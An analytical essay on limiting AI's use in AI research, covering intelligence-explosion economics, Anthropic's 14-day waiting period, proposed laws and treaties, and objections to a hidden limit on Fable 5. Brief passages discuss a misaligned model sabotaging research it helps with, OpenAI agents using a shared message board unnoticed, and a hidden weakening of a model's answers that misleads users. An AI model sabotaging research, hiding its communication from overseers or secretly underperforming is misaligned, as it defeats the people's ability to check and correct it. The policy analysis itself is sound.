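The supply of chips would not stay fixed for long, either. More capable models earn more money, which their developers can spend on more computing power. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add this economic loop to the technological one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change the result if automation spreads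 quickly enough. But they describe the simulation as simple, and a loop that depends on chip production leaves more time for a response than one confined to software.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Research does not have to be fully automated before the feedback becomes important. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists at METR and several universities, ask instead when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and computing power. In their basic calculation, this depends on the product of three quantities:

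- The return to research is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. It plays the role of *r*, though here research effort includes computing power as well as labor.
- The second quantity is how much a more capable model adds to research effort.
- The third is how much better algorithms raise a model's capabilities.

If the product is greater than 1, each improvement in algorithms leads to a larger one, because better algorithms produce better models, which make research more effective. If it is less than 1, each improvement is smaller than the one before.

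The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Using the available data, the group estimates that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the observed gain has been about 9% per point. Compounded over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research about four times as productive, compared with about 2.4 times for a 9% gain.

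By this measure the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is uncertain. The group calls its figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may not reflect how much it helps research as a whole. The return has also risen recently, so the group does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Full automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI adds researchers. They also describe temporary growth spurts. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. When one part of a training system improves quickly, the parts that improve more slowly eventually limit the overall pace.

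The acceleration might also stay narrow. AI systems could become far better at improving algorithms, and at other work that is easy to check, without improving as much at most jobs in the economy. This would only weaken the time argument, because hacking is also fairly easy to check, so some dangerous abilities could arrive early even if the wider economy changed slowly.

### The September 2026 warning

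Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so the concern also comes from inside the industry.

The paper's most confident claim is that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. For months-long projects, it gives mid-2028 as a tentative date, extrapolated from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

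Chan and colleagues also estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and it does not address whether so many researchers could do useful work with the same chips.

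The paper's claim about an intelligence explosion is much more tentative. It says only that one is possible, and describes the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. There is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop, and no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues accept Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that current productivity gains fall short of the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

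They are also cautious about the consequences. AI might surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses them in general, which would give society more time. New technologies would still have to wait for physical experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research, and its abilities might spread widely enough to keep any single state or company from gaining a decisive advantage.

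The case for acting now therefore depends on how much harm an explosion could do and how little time there might be once it began, and does not require an explosion to be likely. The resulting recommendations concentrate on research inside the leading companies, and include outside audits and powers to slow the expansion of automated research. The paper supports limits on developers and limits imposed by law much more directly than it supports limits on customers like those in Fable 5.

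### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball replied to the broader concern about acceleration in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026. He was responding to alarm at a METR study, which had found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In June, Ball had called the hidden limit on Fable 5 "secret sabotage". He now works at OpenAI but states that the views are his own.

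Ball distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron tools to make stronger iron, and railroads carried the materials for new railroads. He considers this the normal pattern in the history of technology. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as he knows, this has never happened. He would like laws to prohibit letting AI control the development of its successors without effective human oversight.

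Ball sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion in AI companies and almost none for strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specified them, guided by their managers' goals. Companies had also greatly increased the computing power they used to run models, which would speed up their research without making it autonomous.

He worries that fear of strong recursion will lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI. He compares this to the climate movement, which he thinks went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use and growth in general. He argues that such rules would sacrifice advances in medicine and materials and would also damage safety, since every frontier company relies on AI to monitor its agents, secure its systems and do alignment research. He prefers independent evaluators inside the largest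 companies, disclosure of incidents, and audits.

This is a good reply to a law that bans AI from AI research altogether, but it is less effective against the three arguments for narrower limits.

The time argument doesn't depend on strong recursion. Ball himself expects that weak recursion could increase capabilities faster than ever over the next year or so and make the leading systems considerably more dangerous in areas such as cryptography and biomedicine. Vaccine makers and legislators would have equally little time to respond whether a person or a model had chosen the research agenda. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a separate model to reach the related result that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate.

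Ball's distinction also doesn't match the threshold that economists use. Self-sustaining acceleration requires only that progress speed up while human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant. A company could keep all its researchers, let them set every goal, and still cross that threshold, while a fully autonomous system could run into diminishing returns and slow down. Ball's actual answer to the time argument is his claim that the delay would be worth less than the medicine and safety research it held up. Someone could accept either that claim or his distinction without accepting the other.

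The distinction barely affects the spillover argument. When a rival's engineers use Claude to build a training cluster, that is clearly weak recursion, and the worry is about what the rival will do with the result. Ball's preferred policies are more relevant. If evaluators and auditors could ensure that every frontier developer had adequate safeguards, there would be less reason to keep strong models from any of them. But he proposes these measures for the largest AI companies, so they might not cover a smaller developer.

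Ball comes closest to answering the sabotage argument, because effective human control makes sabotage harder, but how much harder depends on what people control. Ball's definition of weak recursion includes cases where managers choose every research goal while a model writes the code, runs the experiments and summarizes the results. A misaligned model would then have many chances to interfere unless someone checked its work closely.

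## Limiting developers' own use: waiting periods, laws and treaties

When Anthropic restricted its customers' use of Fable 5 for AI research in June 2026, its own staff kept access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. That month Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organization fast.ai, suggested instead that only the leading laboratory should stop using its top model for frontier work. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

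### Restricting only the leader

Howard's proposal fits the time argument better than the limit on Fable 5 does. The company with the best model can usually do the fastest research, so limiting that company would slow progress the most. It would also let academics and smaller companies keep their tools and narrow the gap. The proposal fits the spillover argument badly, because a careful leader would be held back while less careful rivals caught up.

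But the rule would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. The frontier is the highest capability that anyone has reached, so a follower can advance it too. Suppose company A has the best model and sells access to company B, whose engineers use it to train a better one. The frontier has then advanced even though A kept to the rule. B could also overtake A using only its own models, but more slowly. To prevent the faster route, A would also have to deny B access to its model, which brings back the limits on customers.

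If B also accepts the rule once it leads, A can start again, and the two companies take turns. Suppose both improve at the same speed *v*, and whichever is ahead stops completely. The follower starts a distance *d* behind and continues until it is *d* ahead, so it covers 2*d* while the frontier moves by *d*. The frontier therefore advances at *v*/2. This overestimates the slowdown, because Howard's leader would give up only its best model and could keep working with its staff and older models. A follower that hadn't agreed to the rule wouldn't stop after taking the lead.

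The rule also requires someone to decide which developer is leading. Companies test new models privately for weeks or months, so a company could avoid the limit by not disclosing its best model. A limit on every developer near the frontier avoids this problem and removes the incentive to stay in second place.

### Anthropic's 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a much milder limit on itself. For the first 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also outlines a possible federal law. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

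The limit applies only to using the new model for capability research, which can continue with older models. Safety and security work is exempt and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. An engineer could use a three-day-old model to search Anthropic's systems for security holes, but would have to use its predecessor to design a cheaper training method.

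Two phrases in the wording give Anthropic considerable discretion. "Advances the frontier" could mean a model better than any other company's or just better than Anthropic's last one, by a large or small margin. "After training" starts the wait only once training ends, but developers save checkpoints, copies of a model's parameters at different stages of training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. If staff could use one for research while training continued, the 14-day wait would do little to delay their use of a model with similar capabilities.

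Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says that the waiting period may grow. He argues in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The waiting period lasts a fixed number of days, regardless of any test results.

Several news headlines led with a different measure from the same essay. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips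 to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Of these measures, only the 14-day rule is a usage limit in the sense used here.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a newly trained frontier model for capability research | 14 days after training |
| Pretraining delay | Start of the next model's main training run | At least six weeks |
| Release pause | General sale of new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve |

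The pretraining delay is longer than the waiting period, but Anthropic has committed to it only once, whereas the waiting period would recur with every model that qualifies. The delay may also affect the pace of research less than its length suggests, because smaller-scale internal research continues during it.

### The proposed legal wait

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer waiting period on all companies at or near the frontier. In the passage Häggström quotes, the period is "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. During that time, companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models.

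Amodei presents the wait as a way to draw a line on what he sees as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up chip operations and write code for filtering data. At the other is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks no company should attempt, though AI may become capable of it soon. A ban on the far end alone would require regulators to decide how much human involvement is enough. A waiting period avoids that question by guaranteeing people some time with each model, however much of the later research the model does.

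Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons. The analogy is a good one because a fixed delay has more effect on a fast loop than on a slow one.

The wait is one of five principles in the essay. The others would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside each company, and safety conditions for further increases in capability. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or deploying it internally. The wait would provide time for tests, and under the testing principle, government agencies or licensed third parties could block a release or an internal training run if a model failed.

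### How many generations a year?

Suppose that each generation of models builds the next one, and that the company cannot start building until the wait is over. If building takes *b* days and the wait is *w* days, the number of generations a year is

365 / (*b* + *w*).

Even if building took no time, a 14-day wait would limit the loop to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 90-day wait to about four.

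| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| No time at all | No limit | 26 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A large pretraining run can take three months or more, so the first row is closest to how companies build new models from scratch today. At that pace, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations by about 13%, and a 90-day wait halves it. If automation shortened the cycle to a week, a 14-day wait would remove two-thirds of the generations, and a 90-day wait would remove more than nine-tenths. Anthropic's rule therefore slows development only slightly at the current pace. It would have a larger effect in the runaway loop that Amodei fears, but would still allow 17 generations a year, which is very fast.

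These figures overstate the effect in one respect, because research continues during the wait. The company keeps using its previous model, which may be only slightly worse. This is why Gould and Bostock (2026) found only modest delays when they simulated waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people).

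A limit on generations doesn't limit how much better each one can be. In the feedback model described earlier, progress comes from research effort, so a company could combine several months of improvements into one large step. Larger steps might be harder to supervise, since each new model would differ more from those the staff had studied.

The wait is, in effect, a minimum age for the models that do the research. For capability research, the minimum is two weeks under Anthropic's rule and would be two or three months under the proposed law. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has discussed restricting AI research to systems trained at least nine months ago (cited in annawang, 2026, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*). A nine-month minimum would limit the same loop to about four generations every three years.

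The gaps between Anthropic's recent releases give a rough scale for judging a waiting period. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches article critical of Amodei's essay, dates the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, another 69 days later. A 14-day wait would have taken up about a sixth of the first gap and a fifth of the second. A 60-day wait would have fitted into both gaps, but a 90-day wait would have been longer than either, so Anthropic would have released a new model before it could use the last one for capability research.

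But these are release dates, and the waiting period starts when training ends. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, which Tech Trenches also reports. On that timetable, a 14-day wait would have ended more than three months before release, and Anthropic could have used the model for capability research until then. The rule therefore does little to reduce a developer's head start over its customers. The releases may also be updates to one family of models rather than separate generations, as their version numbers suggest, and it is unclear how large an update would have to be to trigger a new wait.

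### Is 14 days too short?

Häggström calls the commitment so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes that Anthropic could no longer stop AI after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress halts during each wait. Anthropic's rule would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers both assumptions favorable to Anthropic, because there may be fewer generations left and research would continue during the waits.

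The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for the legal proposal, or about 1 to 1.5 years. That is much closer to what Amodei wanted in September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow capability progress enough for risk prevention to keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But the longer figure depends just as heavily on assuming that nothing happens while a company waits.

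The criticism is less damaging if the wait is mainly meant for testing a model before it starts helping to build others. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests and for people to read a good sample of the model's work, but it is less likely to reveal problems that develop slowly. Annawang suggests a legal minimum that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have faults that appear only over long tasks, through memory, or when many copies work together. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI noticed its agents' shared message board only after the Hugging Face break-in, although its models had access to one during months of training.

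Anthropic could adopt the longer wait without a law. Amodei cites competition as his reason for not going further alone, describing the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, adds that investors want companies to release the models they need to keep pace. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days before the announcement.

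Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. So they disagree mostly about how dangerous Anthropic's own work is. There is little reason to protect Anthropic's position if its models are about as likely as its rivals' to cause a catastrophe, but if they are much safer, a long unilateral wait could leave more of the frontier to less safe developers.

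### Who could check?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps the rule. Amodei has not committed the company to recording which research jobs used a new model, or to publishing such a record. The exemption for safety work makes compliance even harder to check, because staff could describe a project as safety work when it also makes models more capable. Anthropic decides whether that description is right, and it has an interest in the answer.

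The pretraining delay is similarly uncertain, since outsiders don't know the original schedule or how much work the company had done in advance. But Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing of 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so some delay probably took place. There is no comparable evidence yet for the 14-day rule.

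Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees, could help. Anthropic has begun to use them. An evaluator who could read the logs of research jobs could see when staff first used a new model, and for what. Amodei suggests that evaluators could also judge whether a project qualifies for the exemption. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that evaluators really get as much access as employees, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR had people inside Anthropic from August to October, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

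Annawang proposes a rule that depends less on trust. Before using a checkpoint internally, a developer must compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact parameters, and file it with an auditor. For a set number of days afterward, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, so an auditor can later check whether the model staff are using matches the filed hash and confirm when the hash was filed.

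This also deals with the ambiguity about when training ends. The waiting period starts separately for each checkpoint, and the rule covers the whole model family once any member is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Training can continue, because updating a model's own parameters doesn't count as using it. Annawang rejects a rule that would also stop the next round of training, since developers would respond by taking fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release a specific model early, for instance to counter another model already doing damage.

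Hashes make dates hard to falsify, but they can't reveal a model that the developer never filed. To find one, an auditor would need to inspect the company's computers, or at least the records of what they had run. The auditor would also have to judge whether staff were really doing safety testing.

### Company safety frameworks

The largest developers already have written policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to do AI research. When a model meets a threshold, these policies usually require stronger safeguards. Constantin reports that a few weeks before the 14-day waiting period, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. It did not take Claude out of that research in response. The waiting period applies only to new models, and Amodei presents it as a voluntary experiment.

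The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two thresholds for what it called AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI would then mainly tighten security to keep the model from being stolen. A model reached "Critical" if it could act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it let OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

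The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise tied its thresholds for AI research mainly to security. It also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reached the most serious levels. A review could in principle keep such a model out of the company's research, but the framework set no waiting period before researchers could use it.

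None of these policies barred a company from using a model for AI research simply because the model was good at it. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold came closest, but only a superhuman research scientist or a large, sustained acceleration would trigger it. A waiting period also covers much less capable models, and it starts before anyone knows how much they will speed up research. The developers wrote these frameworks and can revise them, so if a threshold becomes burdensome, they may loosen or drop it before a model reaches it.

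### OpenAI, Google and Washington

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

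OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of *N* pieces of text that actually appear, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, would use it alongside other evaluations, and has decided to publish its progress on this measure.

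A threshold can hold a model's capability at some level for as long as the safeguards remain inadequate, whether people or AI systems did the research, while a waiting period lets capability rise without limit, provided each step takes long enough. OpenAI has given no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, so its position is even less definite than Anthropic's. However, OpenAI did pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

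Google has shown less sign of slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the reaction to Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". The day before Amodei published his essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had nevertheless welcomed the first essay in September, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

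Parekh adds that people in Washington called the September proposal a hoax. President Trump and several AI companies, including Anthropic, later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to police themselves and admit outside evaluators. Amodei's proposals go further by calling for mandatory testing and legal measures against full recursive self-improvement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. His essay names no bill or sponsor for the waiting period. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing.

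The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow frontier development, with little further preparation. A reader of its blog objected that no existing law gives anyone this power, so an agency would have to find authority in an existing statute or Congress would have to pass a new one. Some people who do not want to slow down yet also support preparing. An open letter on pacing the frontier called for preparing for a possible slowdown, and Mowshowitz describes the debate that followed as partly about whether even this was wise. The case for preparing is that a fast acceleration might leave an agency only a few months, in which it couldn't easily hire auditors, define a frontier model and agree on measurements.

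### Giving the power to a regulator

A law would answer the competitive objection among American companies, since none would lose ground to another by waiting. It would also create a regulator with considerable power over them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in remarks reproduced by Freedom Bunker that Amodei proposes much for aligning AI but nothing for aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects established companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow.

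Amodei's outline partly addresses the second point by exempting companies that are not near the frontier. A small company that used Claude to train a medical chatbot would not have to comply. But a challenger would have to start complying just as it became a serious competitor, with less money for audits than the companies it was chasing. A waiting period costs less than most such requirements because it needs few lawyers, but a company with only one good model would suffer more from a wait than one with several older models to use in the meantime.

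The main danger of abuse comes from the agency's discretion to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, which projects count as safety work and whether to extend the wait. An administration could be stricter with companies it disliked than with one it favored. If it slowed every developer but one, that company would gain a lead it could not have won in open competition, and the law would have increased the concentration of power it was partly meant to prevent. A secret military exemption could have the same effect.

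A fixed waiting period in the statute would leave less room for abuse than a range that officials can extend. Courts could review extensions, and the agency could publish every exemption. Each safeguard has a drawback, however, because a slow and predictable regulator might respond too late to a sudden acceleration. Tech Trenches describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress before Amodei's essay. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only for an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That would have been much harder to abuse than a broad power to extend waiting periods, but of little use against a gradual loss of control over research.

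The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. Amodei now argues that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed.

### A treaty on AI research

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If American work stopped for 90 days while Chinese work continued at full speed, the wait would use up a quarter to half of that lead. Repeated waits could use up all of it, although research with older models would reduce the loss. People who think only a much longer slowdown would be safe therefore have a reason to seek an international agreement.

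Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked AI chips and stopped research that could lead to superintelligence. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

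Article VIII of the draft would restrict research that makes frontier systems more capable or more efficient, along with work on better AI chips. It would also restrict training methods that run on scattered or consumer hardware, since these would let people avoid the limits on large data centers. An international body would divide restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prohibit.

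Article VIII is much broader than Anthropic's waiting period, which only restricts using a new model for research, and only for two weeks. Article VIII would restrict the research itself, even when done by hand. Under any usage limit, researchers can still do the same work with an older model or without one. Article VIII would close that gap, but it would also forbid far more harmless work. For example, a cheaper way to train large models would help hospitals and universities, but the draft could make it illegal because everyone else could use it too.

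Governments would have trouble verifying such a ban. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but a new algorithm can begin as an idea and a few small experiments. The MIRI draft therefore also provides for monitoring people. International inspectors could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Governments would also set up ways to report and contain prohibited discoveries made by accident. These measures would be intrusive, especially for academics who had done nothing wrong, and a state determined to cheat could hide a small group of experts.

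A ban on using AI for AI research might be easier to verify than a ban on human research, because a million automated researchers would need a large collection of chips, which inspectors can find. Inspectors would still have to distinguish a data center used to improve the next model from one used to write software for ordinary customers, since both consume electricity and produce text when viewed from outside. They would need access to the workloads or tamper-resistant records of them, and companies and governments would worry that this would reveal commercial and military secrets.

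Governments would be more tempted to exempt a favored developer under a treaty, because each could gain a military advantage by slowing every project except its own. Foreign inspectors would make this harder, since rival states have a strong incentive to look for such exemptions. But inspectors could not make a government apply the rules fairly to work it had hidden from them, and the first sign of cheating might be a model already far ahead of its rivals.

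## The open-science objection

The researchers who objected to Anthropic's limit on Fable 5 in June 2026 wanted to keep using the best model on sale and to get results they could trust from it. Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, told his followers the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's own project to build an AI scientist, called the concentration of these capabilities "net negative for humanity". The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) quotes Will Brown, research lead at the start-up Prime Intellect, as saying Anthropic seemed to be telling the public that "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research". The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Boaz Barak also criticized the limit.

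Dean Ball worried that Anthropic's hidden limit would hurt the reputation of AI safety. He wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", though he didn't endorse that argument himself.

Some of these critics had interests of their own. Lambert builds open models, and Ball announced soon afterward that he was joining OpenAI, according to River Page of The Free Press. Their objections combine four claims. All four apply to a hidden limit on customers, but only some apply to other limits.

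| Claim | Did the June reversal answer it? | Does it apply to a visible fallback? | Does it apply to a developer's waiting period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders lose a tool that insiders keep | No | Yes | No |
| Independent checking suffers | Partly | Yes, for flagged tasks | Hardly |
| Power gathers in the firm that sets the rules | No | Yes | Only a little |
| Hidden weakening makes results suspect | Mostly | No, if the notices are reliable | No |

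### A tool that insiders keep

An engineer at Anthropic can ask Mythos 5 for a better way to spread a training run over thousands of chips, while a university engineer who asks Fable 5 the same question can now expect an answer from Opus, along with a notice. The notice is useful, but it doesn't give the university engineer a tool as good as the one Anthropic's engineer has.

Neyshabur imagined the model turning away people who work on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Such work falls outside the limit's stated targets, large-scale training and chip design, but Fable 5 also has a biology classifier, and a researcher who trains models on medical data might trigger either safeguard. Readers of Lambert's second post on the subject, *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, described similar worries. One, who builds language models of genomes, had decided not to try Fable. Another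 said the model had flagged a question about why so few people had followed up an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. These anecdotes can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that the safeguards put off some people whose work has little to do with building a frontier model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who defends much of Anthropic's approach in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, questions whether outsiders lost anything. He argues that Anthropic would never have sold Fable without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to the restricted version was Opus for everyone. On this view, a researcher whose request goes to Opus is no worse off than before the launch.

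This is correct if the comparison is with the previous month. But researchers also compete for discoveries, staff and money, so a tool that only some can use puts the others at a disadvantage even if their own work is no slower than before.

A waiting period narrows the gap between a developer and outside researchers, because it keeps the new model from the developer's capability researchers while outsiders keep the models they already had. Anthropic's 14-day rule is too short to narrow the gap much. Amodei's proposed legal wait would narrow it more, and would not affect universities unless they were training models near the frontier.

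### Checking a company's claims

Lambert argues that science can't advance inside a single organization, because an idea becomes accepted only after independent researchers have tested it. AI models are now part of that process, because researchers test the models themselves and use them to test other ideas.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared the limit would keep academics from benchmarking Fable 5. The AI Daily Brief's *Why Fable 5 Is The Most Controversial AI Release Ever* (2026) includes a comment from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who pointed out that if classifiers secretly misfired, outside evaluators could no longer credibly measure the best models.

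Suppose a benchmark contains 100 AI engineering tasks, and the classifier flags 20 of them. An unrestricted Fable 5 would solve 64 of the other 80 tasks and 10 of the flagged ones, for a score of 74%. If Opus takes over the flagged tasks and solves 5, the score falls to 69%. Under the hidden limit, the evaluators would have had no sign that the limit had affected the results, and would have attributed a similarly low score to Fable alone when they published it.

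With a visible fallback, they can exclude the flagged tasks and accurately report 64 out of 80. But the excluded tasks are the ones that would show how well the model can help build its successor. People worried about accelerating AI research need that information, so the reversal solves only part of the problem.

It also makes Anthropic's own scores harder to reproduce. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert notes that customers may not get the published benchmark results because some of their prompts will go to Opus. Anthropic can give selected evaluators an unrestricted model, but the company then chooses who checks its work. A waiting period doesn't create this problem, and it could help if outside evaluators used the time to test the model.

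### How a hidden limit can reverse a result

The harm to research that only uses the model is less obvious. A university group might, for example, invent a way to train language models on cheap, scattered computers. To find out whether its method needs less computing power than the standard one, the group might ask Fable 5 to write and tune the code for both.

Suppose the standard method needs 100 units of computing power to reach a given level of performance, and the new one needs 90 if the code is good. Plenty of good code already exists for the standard method, so the group needs little help with it. The new method needs original code for distributed training, which was one of the targets of the hidden limit. If the weakened help leads to code that uses 15% more computing power, the new method will appear to need 90 × 1.15 = 103.5 units.

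| Help from the model | Standard method | New method | What the group concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help with both | 100 | 90 | New method needs 10% less |
| Hidden weakening on the new method only | 100 | 103.5 | New method needs 3.5% more |
| Visible fallback to Opus for both, with 10% waste | 110 | 99 | New method needs 10% less |

The hidden limit has made a real improvement look like a failure. The new method appears worse than the standard one if its code is more than about 11% more wasteful. Repeating the experiment wouldn't help, because repetition averages out random errors but not a bias that affects the same method every time. Weakened help with the standard method would cause the opposite error, making a useless new method look good.

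Neither the group nor readers of its published paper can tell whether the idea is bad, the group's work is flawed or the model performed below its full ability. Aakash Gupta, whose post The AI Daily Brief also cites, concluded that every evaluation would need a caveat.

The reversal mostly fixes this. Once the group sees that Opus wrote some of the code, it can run both halves of the experiment with Opus and get a fair comparison, though with a weaker tool. If Anthropic now reports every intervention, only results from the first few days after the launch remain doubtful.

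That last condition requires trust, because no user can prove that a company hasn't weakened an answer. Ball approved of the reversal but expected the distrust to linger and to affect more than Anthropic, The AI Daily Brief reports. Vetted partners could partly check for weakened answers by giving the same prompts to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and looking for gaps between the answers that no notice explains.

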